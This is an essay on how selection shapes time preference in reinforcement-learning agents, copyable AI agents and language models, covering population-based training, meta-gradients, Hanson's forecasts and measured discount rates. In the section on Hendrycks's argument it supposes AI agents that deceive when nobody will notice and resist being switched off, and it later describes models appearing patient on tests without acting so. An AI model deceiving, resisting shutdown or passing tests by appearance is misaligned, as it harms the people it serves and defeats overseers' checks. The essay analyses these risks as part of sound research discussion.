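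The agents also received small rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. In the first version, a single discount factor applied to all rewards and increased during training. Engineers sometimes set a similar schedule by hand. Elfwing and colleagues cite one that moves the factor 2 per cent closer to 1 at each adjustment until it reaches 0.99.

Liu and colleagues then gave each reward its own discount factor. The horizons for goals and for moving the ball towards the goal grew longer, while the horizon for running to the ball grew shorter once the agents had learned to move. The players all chased the ball early on, but later they spread out and made more long passes.

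The version with separate discount factors learned faster, taking 15 billion steps to reach a level that took the best single-factor version 35 billion. But it did not clearly become the better player. It later fell behind the single-factor version against a fixed set of test teams, although it earned the highest rating in a tournament between all the trained agents.

### Why frequent selection favours early gains

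Suppose a warehouse robot moves one parcel per step. If it first spends 20 steps clearing an aisle, it can move 1.5 parcels per step from then on. A robot that maximises its discounted number of parcels will clear the aisle if 1.5γ²⁰ is greater than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.98. An outer loop has to choose between a robot with a factor of 0.95, which starts moving parcels at once, and one with a factor of 0.99, which clears the aisle first:

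| How the outer loop scores and selects | Score with a factor of 0.95 | Score with a factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all parcels equally, selects after 50 steps | 50 | 45 |
| Counts all parcels equally, selects after 200 steps | 200 | 270 |
| Discounts parcels by 0.97 per step, selects after 200 steps | 33 | 27 |

In the first row, the outer loop doesn't discount parcels, but it still copies the impatient robot because most of the benefit of clearing the aisle comes after selection. If it waits 200 steps before selecting, it copies the patient robot instead. In the third row, the interval is long enough, but the outer loop's discounting gives the impatient robot the higher score.

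An outer loop can select early without favouring impatience if it also credits each robot with the parcels it can still move. After 50 steps, the robot that cleared the aisle can move 225 parcels in the next 150 steps, and the other can move 150. Adding these to the parcels already moved gives 270 and 200, the same as in the second row. Fisher's reproductive value gives animals the same kind of credit. But the outer loop needs a good estimate of how many parcels each robot will move, and a robot that has just cleared an aisle has no record of moving parcels faster.

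The outer loops of Jaderberg and of Elfwing scored complete episodes, so late rewards counted in full. Frequent selection could still favour low discount factors, because agents with low factors often learn faster. An agent with a higher factor may do worse at first and better later, but population-based training replaces it if it falls into the bottom fifth in the meantime. This could explain why the factor fell early in Alien and small-board Tetris and then recovered, but Elfwing and colleagues didn't test different selection intervals.

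Jaderberg and colleagues call their method greedy for a related reason. In populations of ten or fewer, it tended to produce worse and more variable results because it could copy one promising agent too widely and lose the alternatives. Populations of 20 to 40 were large enough for consistent improvement.

Liu and colleagues slowed selection by making an agent that had copied another collect fresh experience before it resumed learning. For a further period after that, the outer loop could neither replace the agent nor copy it. These delays gave new settings time to take effect and kept the population more varied. A 2021 variant, Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training, is instead based on the assumption that if two networks perform about equally well, the one improving faster will end up better. It uses this to keep part of the population training for long-term performance.

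### Calculating the effect of a small change

Population-based training tests a discount factor by training an agent with it. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) showed in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* how a single agent can instead calculate whether to raise or lower its discount factor.

The agent first uses its current discount factor, γ, to update its parameters, θ:

θ′ = θ + f(θ, γ).

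It then tests the new parameters on other experience, using an outer objective J(θ′) with a fixed discount factor of its own. By the chain rule, the effect of γ on the result is

dJ/dγ = (dJ/dθ′) × (dθ′/dγ).

The last term is how much a slightly different γ would have changed the update, and the term before it is how much that change would have affected the test. The agent moves γ a little in the direction that improves J, then repeats. This derivative is called a meta-gradient.

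Suppose an agent estimates the value of a state at 4. It then receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state that it values at 5. With γ at 0.8, the new target for the first state is 1 + 0.8 × 5, or 5, and the agent moves its estimate halfway there, to 4.5. In the test, the total undiscounted reward from the first state is 6, so the squared error is 1.5², or 2.25.

If γ had been 0.81, the target would have been 5.05 and the new estimate 4.525, cutting the squared error to about 2.18. The derivative of the squared error with respect to γ is −2 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 5, or −7.5, so with a step size of 0.01 the agent raises γ from 0.8 to 0.875. If the total reward had been 3 instead of 6, the same calculation would have lowered γ to 0.725. A single noisy result can move γ in the wrong direction, so the agent needs many small steps.

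Xu and colleagues illustrated the method with a sequence of ten states in which the reward alternated between a fixed 0.1 and a random number that averaged zero. The outer objective was to predict the total undiscounted reward, and each state had its own discount factor. The method learned high factors for states with fixed rewards and low factors for states with random ones. An outer loop that doesn't discount can therefore select low factors for training, because they reduce the noise that the agent learns from.

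### What happened on Atari games

Xu and colleagues then trained an existing agent, IMPALA, on 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of each. They adjusted one discount factor per game throughout training. The table gives the median score across the games as a percentage of human performance. The fixed factor in each row is also the one that the outer objective used when the agent learned its own:

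| Start of each game | Fixed factor, also used in outer objective | Score with fixed factor | Score with learned factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from human play | 0.99 | 144% | 233% |
| Position from human play | 0.995 | 212% | 268% |
| After a few idle moves | 0.99 | 192% | 281% |
| After a few idle moves | 0.995 | 257% | 276% |

Learning the discount factor improved scores in every comparison, but raising the fixed factor from 0.99 to 0.995 by hand achieved about three quarters of the gain in the 0.99 rows. After this change, learning the factor added 56 percentage points in games started from human positions and only 18 in games started after idle moves. When the agent also learned a second setting, which controls how much it relies on its own value estimates, the scores in the 0.995 rows rose to 293 and 288 per cent respectively.

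Someone still has to choose the discount factor in the outer objective. In tests that started from positions reached by human players, an agent that learned its own discount factor scored 35 points higher when the outer objective used 0.995 instead of 0.99. Xu and colleagues point out that an outer objective could cover a longer period than the original task, spanning many episodes.

Changing the discount factor during training can also make an agent's earlier value estimates wrong, since a state worth 100 with a factor of 0.99 can be worth 200 with a factor of 0.995. Xu and colleagues solved this by giving the agent its current discount factor as an input. Without that input, an agent with a learned factor scored 183 per cent from human starting positions, compared with 212 per cent for an agent with a fixed factor of 0.995.

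Meta-gradients have their own version of the selection interval. In the Atari experiments, the agent adjusted the discount factor based only on its effect on the next update. The agent evaluated that update using short stretches of play plus an estimate of the value of everything that would follow, so it could take distant rewards into account. But it could not detect the benefit of a change that made several updates worse before it helped. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that most methods for tuning during a single training run account for only the next update, although accounting for several can give better results.

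### From tuning the factor to learning the rule

Later agents extended the idea. In 2020, a self-tuning actor-critic (an agent that learns both a policy and a value function) used meta-gradients to adjust many more of its settings. DeepMind's Agent57, introduced the same year, learned several policies with different discount factors and amounts of exploration, and chose between them for each episode according to how well they had recently scored. Because short and long horizons were both available throughout training, Agent57 did not have to move one discount factor gradually from short to long.

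*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) replaced the formula for the agent's learning target with a neural network. In the earlier example, the target was 1 + 0.8 × 5, and the agent could change only the 0.8. Here the outer loop can change how the agent combines rewards and value estimates. It calculates how the network affects a series of updates, then tests the resulting agent. In 2025, a DeepMind team reported in *Nature* that a learning rule discovered by many agents across many environments outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari games.

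Developers of language models mostly fix the discount factor at 1, but they can still introduce impatience through the outer loop, for example by choosing between training methods after a short trial. They would then reject a method that performs better only in a longer run, even though neither they nor the models discounted anything. The robot that cleared the aisle lost after 50 steps for the same reason.

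## What the models predict for copyable AI agents

If AI agents multiplied by copying, and copies kept the originals' traits, selection could shape their patience much as it may have shaped ours. The economist Robin Hanson (1997) argued in *Evolved Preferences*, a post to a futurist mailing list, that this would make them far more patient than people. He predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability.

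### Hanson's argument

Hanson combined two results. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that if everyone keeps reinvesting, the investors who end up with most of the wealth have accurate beliefs, logarithmic utility and the lowest discount rate. An investor with logarithmic utility reinvests a share of her wealth equal to her discount factor. If two such investors start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, but one has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.95, the first will have 62 times as much as the second after a hundred periods.

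The other result was that a sexual parent discounts by a factor of two per generation. Hanson credited this to Hansson and Stuart, along with the finding that young men discount more than children or men over 35, but both findings match Rogers's 1994 paper, and Hansson and Stuart's model has no sexual reproduction. Because an asexual parent has no reason to halve the value of its offspring, Hanson expected asexual lineages to win once they could exchange useful information without sex.

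Several readers objected under the heading *Re: Evolved Preferences*. Peter McCluskey (1997) pointed out that DNA could always reproduce without sex, but had evolved sex, which takes more resources, because it adapts better. Hanson replied that organisms used to have few long-term investments besides children, so asexual lineages gained little from their patience. He added that sex had also been their only good way to pass on information about building better organisms, whereas AIs and uploads (software copies of human minds) might trade designs and knowledge on a vast scale.

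Steve Witham thought that any such exchange between lineages was a kind of sex. Hanson answered by separating values from beliefs. An agent can learn facts from thousands of sources and still inherit its values from one parent, and the factor of two depends only on how it inherits values. This is a good answer as long as values and beliefs stay separate. If an agent bought a component that also changed how it weighed the future, its copies might not share its patience.

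McCluskey also asked whether a 1,001st copy of someone would be worth more than a second unique child. He imagined a trillion copies of himself, isolated for experiments, that would dominate any average but have no effect on society. Measured by reproductive value, an isolated copy that nobody will ever copy is worth nothing, apart from any help it gives to others. The 1,001st copy is worth as much as the first only if it is as likely to be copied.

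Curt Adams (1997) objected that fashions and religious beliefs work against patience yet spread well. Hanson agreed that ideas might promote less patience than genes do. If today's host gives something up for a future host who has a 10 per cent chance of holding the same idea, the sacrifice has to return tenfold to benefit the idea.

### Why haven't cultures become patient already?

Hanson (2003), in *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, repeated the forecast based on a newer paper by Blume and Easley, this time predicting descendants who don't discount future consumption at all. Blume and Easley's result holds in complete markets, where people can trade against every possible event, but can fail in incomplete ones. Lee Corbin (2003) replied by asking to what extent selection had produced today's people, and how many Americans were Bayesians.

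Hanson himself raised a harder problem for the forecast. Nations, religions and firms don't reproduce sexually, and many outlive any person. Returns on investment have long exceeded economic growth, so a patient culture could have bought a growing share of the world by saving. In the 2018 essay *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asked why none had done so and considered three explanations. Genes may still control culture. People may be so bad at long-term planning that groups learned not to trust their plans. Or cultures may not yet have found a general way to hold assets and carry out plans over long periods. He leaned towards the last, and in *Long Views Are Competitive* he still predicted that our descendants would take much longer views.

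Even a lineage that escapes the factor of two won't be patient unless it can stop the people or agents who manage its savings from wasting or stealing them. Exact copies might find this easier than nations do, because a copy that shares its owner's values has less reason to steal, though it could still plan badly.

### Exact and nearly exact copying

In Rogers's model, the discount rate on a gift to a descendant is −(ln R)/T plus the population growth rate, where R is relatedness and T is the length of a generation. For exact copies, R = 1, so the first term is zero and the discount rate equals the population growth rate.

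When generations are short, however, copying has to be very accurate to keep the first term small. Suppose a developer makes a new generation every month and adjusts it slightly, so that a copy has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its parent's attitude to the future. The first term is 0.01 per month, or 12 per cent a year. That is five times Rogers's 2.4 per cent for people, who are much less closely related to their children but have far longer generations.

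Rogers's formula covers gifts from parent to offspring, so it doesn't show that copies would be more patient about their own futures. Robson and colleagues give a reason to expect them to be less patient. In their model, sexual parents give their young less than they otherwise would, which makes the parents more likely to survive and therefore more patient. Exact copying removes that effect, so an agent would give more to its copies, take more risks with its own survival, and discount its own later benefits more steeply.

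### No ageing and no childhood

A reader who commented on Hanson's 2018 essay thought he had overstated the role of kinship. The reader argued that people give to their children instead of their future selves largely because they age, and that an asexual creature that aged would face the same problem. The reader is right about the choice between self and child. An ageless woman with a 1 per cent chance of dying each year could save for herself at a discount rate of about 1 per cent, without giving anything to a half-related child. Agelessness and exact copying are therefore separate ways to avoid the factor of two.

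Without ageing, the remaining causes of mortality are deletion and obsolescence. Deletion is a hazard like any other, and so is obsolescence if operators switch off old models without warning. But if customers gradually want fewer copies of an old model, the reproductive value of each copy falls over time, as a woman's does in Rogers's theory. A woman can escape the decline by giving resources to a daughter, but a copy can't escape it by giving them to a fresh copy of the same model, which is just as obsolete.

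Copying also removes childhood, the stage of life when mortality and population growth don't directly affect discounting. An agent copied from a trained original starts as an adult, so both directly affect its discounting from the beginning.

Skipping childhood speeds up growth as well. Suppose operators copy each trained agent at a steady rate of 1.39 times a year and delete none. If copies need no training, the population doubles every six months. If each new agent needs a year of training before anyone can copy it, the Euler-Lotka equation becomes

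g = 1.39 e^(−g),

which gives a growth rate of 0.69, or one doubling a year. Removing the training year therefore doubles a trained agent's discount rate on copies, from 69 to 139 per cent.

### A fast-growing population and a stationary one

For an ageless agent that is ready to copy, the discount rate on its own later copies is population growth plus the deletion hazard. Two cases show how widely it can vary. In the first, copies double every six months and nobody deletes any, so the rate is 2 × ln 2, or 139 per cent a year. In the second, the population is stationary and each copy faces a 5 per cent deletion hazard, so the rate is 5 per cent. To give up one copy now, an agent would need this many later:

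| Delay | Doubling every six months, no deletion | Stationary, 5 per cent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 1.05 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 1.28 |
| 10 years | about 1 million | 1.65 |

In the first case, a copy one year from now counts for only a quarter of a copy today, because a copy made today will have become four by then and the agent is comparing shares of a growing population. This steep discount may seem at odds with Hanson's patient future, but it doesn't mean the agent is neglecting the future.

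Selection in a fast-growing population therefore still favors any investment that returns more than population growth. Suppose an agent can use its computing time either to make one copy, which would become four in a year, or to build a tool that would produce enough resources for five copies in the same year. It should build the tool, because its lineage will end up with more copies. If the tool would produce enough for only three, the agent should make the copy.

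Improvements that every later copy inherits can be worth a long wait. Suppose a lineage stops copying for a month to improve its code, and then grows at 149 per cent a year instead of 139. The pause leaves it 11 per cent smaller than an otherwise identical rival that kept copying. It catches up about 14 months after it resumes copying and then stays ahead.

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, read Hanson's forecast as a stable world with low growth and low interest rates. Hanson answered that interest rates should track growth rates, "which should be as high as possible". A summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a society of brain emulations, suggests that the economy might double in less than a month. If the number of copies doubled every month, the discount rate on a copy would be 832 per cent a year.

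In the stationary case, the 5 per cent rate applies to benefits that only this copy can use. If the copy saves computing credits that an identical copy would inherit, its lineage loses nothing when it is deleted, so the discount rate on the credits is zero. Most of the emulations in *The Age of Em* are temporary copies that face deletion after a short task. Selection could still favour careful work by such a copy on a project that other copies will finish years later. When Damien Sullivan asked whether the forecast was about all asexuals or only immortal ones, Hanson thought the analysis was the same for both. That is true of savings that copies can inherit, but not of benefits that end with their owner.

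### When one fault strikes every copy

Copies that run the same weights can share a flaw, and copies in one data centre can lose power together. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the operator withdraws a model, its chance of lasting 14 years is slightly below even, however many copies there are.

Withdrawal alone, like human extinction, doesn't select for impatience. It matters when many models compete. Suppose there is room for a fixed number of copies, and copies of the remaining models fill any places that fall empty. The discount rates then depend on who bears the risk:

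| Risk of 5 per cent a year | Rate on a copy's own later copies | Rate on savings that another copy of the model can inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Operators delete single copies independently | 5% | 0% |
| Operators withdraw whole models | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, the remaining models grow by 5 per cent a year on average as they fill empty places, so savings must grow as fast to keep their value. The last column agrees with Growiec and Prettner's model of a gene's lineage. If copying loses nothing, their discount rate includes only the shared risk and no longer individual mortality.

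A disaster that spares some copies of every model can raise the discount rate much more than it could for people. Suppose a security failure has a 5 per cent chance each year of destroying 90 per cent of all copies. In a population with no long-run growth, the average discount rate is 0.05 × ln 10, or 11.5 per cent a year, about twice Robson and Robalino's ceiling for people. Copies that double every six months would recover in 20 months. Their discount rate would be 139 per cent a year during the recovery, then fall back to the ordinary deletion hazard. A rule that adjusted the rate to current growth would therefore do better than any fixed rate.

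It is less clear whether sharing the risk adds anything by itself. Robatto and Szentes's objection applies more strongly to copies than to people, because the copies' birth and death rates don't depend on age. The 11.5 per cent is just their average continuous death rate.

Hanson's prediction of risk aversion also depends on whether copies share outcomes. Suppose a bet triples an agent's resources half the time and cuts them to a fifth otherwise. If a million copies each take a separate bet, their lineage's resources grow by about 60 per cent. If they all bet on the same event, a win and a loss together leave them with 60 per cent of what they had, a typical loss of about 23 per cent per bet. Selection should favour lineages that refuse the shared bet and accept the separate ones. Agents with the same weights are likely to reach the same conclusion from the same news, so many bets that look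 separate may be shared.

### Adaptive values or long-term strategy

So far selection has acted on how an agent trades copies now against copies later, but agents with very different goals could make the same trades. One agent might value copies and computing power for their own sake. Another might care only about making paintings, but plan far enough ahead to gather computing power first so that it can make more paintings later. The two behave alike while both are gathering. An agent with neither adaptive values nor a long-term strategy would start painting at once and fall behind.

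Adaptive values and long-term strategy can therefore substitute for each other, so selection on behaviour need not produce a single pure rate of time preference. It allows a wider range of rates when resources grow faster. Suppose the painter can quadruple its resources every year, and the number of paintings it can make is proportional to its resources. It will keep reinvesting if it gives next year's paintings more than a quarter of the weight it gives this year's. Painters with annual discount factors of 0.3 and 0.99 would both reinvest everything, so selection wouldn't favour either. If growth slowed to 5 per cent a year, only painters with a factor above about 0.95 would keep reinvesting, and selection would remove the less patient ones.

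Whether selection eliminates impatient painters also depends on what else they value. An agent that disliked painting today and enjoyed copying itself could have a discount factor of zero and still keep up with patient agents, because copying would be immediately rewarding. Elfwing and Doya's robots relied on a similar substitute for patience when evolution gave them extra rewards for useful steps.

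This suggests that while agents plan badly, selection should act mainly on their values, because only agents that happen to want adaptive things will do them. Once agents plan well, those with quite different aims can all compete, so selection should depend more on the quality of their strategies and on their patience. If good planners appear after only a few generations, values that don't help an agent spread, such as a slight concern for people, will have had less time to disappear.

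The substitution is imperfect. The painter intends to paint eventually, and any computing power it spends on painting can't go to copying. An agent that wants only copies never faces that trade-off. A painter can also misjudge when to stop gathering, whereas an agent with simpler drives has less to work out.

### When impatient replicators win

Selection can favour impatience when there are unclaimed resources. Anders Sandberg (1997) suggested in the mailing-list exchange that the fastest settlers would leave the most descendants at the edge of a civilisation spreading through space, while careful Bayesians would do better in the centre, where resources were limited.

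Suppose two lineages start with 1,000 copies each. The first starts copying itself at once and doubles every six months. The second spends a year improving its design and then doubles every four months. After two years the first has 16,000 copies and the second has 8,000. Both reach 64,000 after three years, and from then on the second is larger. If there is room for only 24,000 copies, the first lineage will hold two thirds of the places when they run out. Whether it keeps them depends on whether the better design can later displace it.

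A patient planner that foresaw the shortage would also copy itself first and improve later. Selection therefore favors haste when resources are open, whether that haste comes from impatience or from good strategy.

Insecure holdings have a more direct effect. If a copy in the stationary population faces a 5 per cent yearly hazard of deletion and a 30 per cent yearly hazard of losing its savings to thieves, those savings must return 35 per cent a year to be worth keeping for its own use. Copies already running on many machines may be harder to steal than a store of credits, which favours copying now. Hanson similarly thinks human groups have invested in fertility and in winning converts partly because those gains are hard to steal. Rivals may also copy improvements to software. The lineage that paused for a month would never recover its 11 per cent loss if its rivals could immediately adopt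 the better code for free.

Frequent replacement can favour impatience among lineages of copies, as it did among the warehouse robots. If an operator compares the improved lineage with its unimproved rival six months after the pause began and keeps only the larger, the operator will delete the improved lineage, because it will have grown by a factor of only 1.86 while the rival will have doubled. After two years, the improved lineage would have grown by a factor of 17.3 and the rival by a factor of 16, so the operator would keep the improved lineage. Replacing individual copies just as often would not favour impatience in this way if each replacement came from the same lineage and inherited the improvement.

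## Whether AI systems undergo this kind of selection

The predicted discount rates for copyable agents apply only if AI systems evolve by something like natural selection. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for it: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes, so software can meet them. But the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that the conditions are minimal and that a population can meet them to different degrees.

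### Weights, files and firms

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so selection among copies can't change anything. Selection can act only between different models, and customers run some far more than others. Selection also requires inheritance, which is doubtful here. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further, produces a version that resembles the original. But a model trained from scratch may combine data and methods from several predecessors, including rivals' models, and so have no clear parents. Boudry and Friederich think selection has less effect when lineages mix like this.

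An agent can also consist largely of small text files that someone runs on a rented model, with instructions in one file and notes from earlier work in another. The agents in *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, could write notes to themselves and read them in later rounds. Anyone can copy, edit or merge such files, so variants are easy to make and a popular one could spread quickly.

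Whether the copy inherits the original's patience depends on the model that runs it. Mazyaki and colleagues told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only two changed their choices nearly as much as the test allowed, and some, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. A file that makes an agent patient on one model might therefore have no effect on another, or make the agent less patient.

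Firms vary in how long they test a model before releasing it and how much they spend on long-term research. They keep many of their habits when staff leave, and successful firms grow and attract imitators. But a firm can grow without producing offspring, which is why Boudry and Friederich count human societies as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. A firm's patience is also distinct from its models' patience, since a company that rushes its own decisions can sell a model that advises customers to save.

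### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that selection will tend to make them selfish. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He expects competing companies and armed forces to adopt the agents that get the best results and to give them more and more decisions.

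Suppose two AI agents negotiate contracts for different firms. One never deceives, and the other deceives when nobody is likely to find out. They do equally well when honesty is no disadvantage, and the second does better otherwise, so its firm wins more business and runs more copies of it. An agent that is hard to switch off has a similar advantage, because it stays in use longer. Software generations can also be very short, so these traits could spread much faster than in animals.

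This argument implies that an agent's time preference would come to serve the growth of its own lineage, whatever its users wanted. That wouldn't necessarily make the agent patient. In the models of copyable agents, its discount rate could be low when the population is stable and savings are secure, or very high when copies multiply quickly.

Boudry and Friederich argue that the weak step is the inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. Selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals because nobody chooses which of them breed. Lewontin's conditions can also be met when somebody does choose, and the results can then be quite different.

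### The domestication reply

Dog breeders have often bred from meek, obedient dogs and killed the ones that bit people. This satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions, but it selects against aggression. Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. They argue that AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. That doesn't make the systems safe, since breeders also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

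Competition need not undo this control. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines for accidents. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has far more uses than an aircraft and is harder to understand. They reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing genetics, though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

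If AI systems are domesticated, their time preferences should follow whatever their selectors reward. A bank might want an adviser that gives full weight to a customer's retirement, while an advertising company might want a chatbot that maximises this week's clicks. The growth rate of the number of copies would not directly affect these preferences.

The selectors may still get a time preference they didn't want. Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from unconscious selection, in which people keep their favourite animals and change the breed without meaning to. Choosing an AI assistant after a short trial could work the same way. As with the warehouse robots, users would tend to keep the one that produced results soonest, even if they would have preferred the one that did better over a year.

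Tests can also mislead developers. Boudry and Friederich argue that the worry about AI systems hiding selfish aims is circular, because such systems would already have to be selfish. But selection can favour a false appearance without any system intending to deceive. Suppose a developer uses a questionnaire to screen 1,000 variants for patience. Fifty answer patiently and work patiently, while 150 answer patiently but don't work patiently. If the developer keeps all 200, three quarters of them will lack the trait that the questionnaire was meant to find.

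This is a realistic concern. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found that what models said about taking shortcuts poorly predicted what they did when working as agents.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power, selection could well make them selfish and dominance-seeking. They add that even then, very capable systems might deliberately design their successors, in which case the successors' patience would depend on what the designers wanted.

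### Measured discounting in language models

Early tests of language models found very steep discounting. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated that GPT discounted money at roughly 170 to 220 per cent a year. The rate was higher in languages that mark the future more strongly in their grammar. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used sums of up to $1,000 and delays of one month to 50 years, and found that every model discounted more steeply than people.

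Later estimates are much lower. *EconEvals* asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, a year or five years. It asked each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half the repeats, and estimated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. The rates ran from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

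Ozer and Nti used the Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists developed for people. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, and assumes hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + kt), with the delay t in days. Somebody who is indifferent between $54 today and $55 in 117 days has a k of

(55/54 − 1)/117 = 0.00016,

while indifference between $11 today and $30 in a week implies a k of 0.25. The pattern of answers places a person, or a model, somewhere between these limits. Seven recent models had median values between 0.0003 and 0.006. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give about 0.013 for people.

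The results are easier to compare as the present value of $100 due in a year, although for the Kirby questionnaire this means extending the curve beyond the delays it covers:

| Test | Who chose | Present value of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* | GPT | $31 to $37 |
| *EconEvals* | 16 models | $89 to $96 |
| Ozer and Nti | seven models | $31 to $90 |
| Kirby questionnaire | people | $17 |

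Between 2023 and 2026, language models went from looking less patient than people to looking more patient. This is not good evidence of selection, because the tests differ and the newer models are better at the arithmetic. The *EconEvals* question is also about what is best for a user, and a user who can earn 5 per cent at a bank should choose $100 now over $103 in a year. A model that recommends the $100 is giving sound financial advice, which reveals little about any time preference of its own.

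### How much the wording matters

*EconEvals* found that some changes of wording made little difference. When it gave the user one of 36 names, differences between the six models tested still explained 98 per cent of the variation in the estimated rates. *Sparks of Rationality* is less encouraging, because the models that chose inconsistently included several that reason before answering.

Pressure had a much larger effect than names. Ozer and Nti gave each model the questionnaire 30 times under each of five conditions. Telling a model in a new conversation that it was under pressure multiplied k by 2.8 on average, though k didn't change for three of the seven models. Adding the same sentence after a first round of answers in the same conversation multiplied k by 12.6. For a model with an initial k of 0.001, the value of $100 due in 100 days would fall from $91 to $78 in the first case and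 to $44 in the second.

A story about repeated failure and criticism, which never mentioned pressure, raised k by only 1.4. That effect disappeared when Ozer and Nti removed sets of answers that gave the same letter to every question. They conclude that the models mostly treated the repeated question as a request to answer differently. That seems right, and it makes k look more like a response to the conversation than a trait that a copy would inherit.

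Models may also learn from training data how an AI is supposed to answer. In Ozer and Nti's pilot study, a Qwen model chose the later reward all 27 times, with the explanation that an AI has no immediate need for money. After a follow-up about pressure, it chose the immediate reward 21 times. The two models that responded best to Mazyaki and colleagues' instructions also gave future-oriented answers when told to act as an AI. If newer models learn such answers from text that older models wrote, apparent patience could spread between models without anyone copying weights.

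### Patience and the ability to finish long tasks

An AI system with a stable preference for later outcomes would make similar trade-offs when the wording changed, when the stakes were real and when nobody was asking about patience. A patient choice on a questionnaire, such as $110 in a year over $100 now, does not establish that a model has such a preference. Neither does completing a week of programming, which shows that an agent can plan, remember what it has done and recover from mistakes.

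An agent can be able to complete long tasks without making patient choices, or the reverse. An agent that gave no weight to next week could still finish a week-long task if it received a reward for every step, or if its instructions always specified the next step. Another could care a great deal about next week but lose track of the task on the first afternoon.

In *EconEvals*, too, models that did well on long tasks did not always have low discount rates. Besides the choices about money, *EconEvals* gave eight models business tasks that lasted up to 100 rounds, such as setting prices in a changing market. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best at pricing and purchasing, but its choices implied a discount rate of 11.3 per cent, the second highest. GPT-5, which did best at assigning workers to jobs, had a rate of 4.9 per cent.

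Part of the Gemini figure came from its reluctance to wait a month, which *EconEvals* suggests could reflect a cost of switching. If a model wants an extra $1 on $100 for the inconvenience of any wait, however long, it will seem to discount at 12 per cent a year over one month but at only 1 per cent over a year. A single estimated rate can therefore reflect something unrelated to how much the model values later benefits.

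Working out what a given interest rate implies is a separate skill. *EconEvals* tested this by telling 15 models which rate the user wanted them to apply, and each chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, the order of the options affected a small Qwen model's preference only when it had a deadline to meet. Some of the smaller Claude models followed a simple rule that worked well for short deadlines but failed for longer ones.

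### What selection on time preference would look like

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the ways in which the average of a trait can change. If z is an agent's patience and w is the number of copies it leaves, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Only the first term, the covariance Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if patient agents leave more copies. Here w̄ is the average number of copies, Δz is the difference in patience between an agent and its copies, and E is the average over all agents. If a developer retrains every model to be more patient, the change appears in the second term, even if patient models were no more popular than others.

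A positive first term isn't enough to show that selection acts on patience, though. Suppose that operators care only about ability, and leave two copies of each capable agent and one of each less capable agent:

| Type of agent | Number now | Number next year |
|---|---|---|
| Capable and patient | 40 | 80 |
| Capable and impatient | 10 | 20 |
| Less capable and patient | 10 | 10 |
| Less capable and impatient | 40 | 40 |

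The patient share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Dividing the covariance, 0.15, by the average number of copies, 1.5, gives the same increase of 0.10. Patience spread because most capable agents happened to be patient, not because anybody selected for it. Among capable agents, the patient share is still 80 per cent. If capable, patient agents had left 2.2 copies each and capable, impatient ones 1.2, that share would have risen to 88 per cent. This would be evidence of selection on patience, provided that the two groups also matched in price, speed and anything else that users care about.

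*EconEvals* can't provide this evidence, because it didn't record how many copies of each model people ran. Its results suggest that more capable models don't always make more patient choices. The estimated discount rate fell from 11.4 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 6.8 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Google's Pro models, it fell from 7.4 per cent in Gemini 1.5 to 5.4 per cent in Gemini 2.5, then rose to 11.3 per cent in Gemini 3, the most capable of the three.

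An experiment could separate selection for time preference from selection for ability more cleanly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the small Qwen model's choices by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it ran. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one rose by a factor of 3.4, though stronger settings made its writing worse. Researchers could use this method to make patient and impatient versions of one model and check that both do equally well on ordinary tasks. They could then give both to users without labels and count how many people keep and copy each. If the patient version spread after year-long trials but not after week-long ones, trial length would be affecting selection for time preference, with ability held constant.
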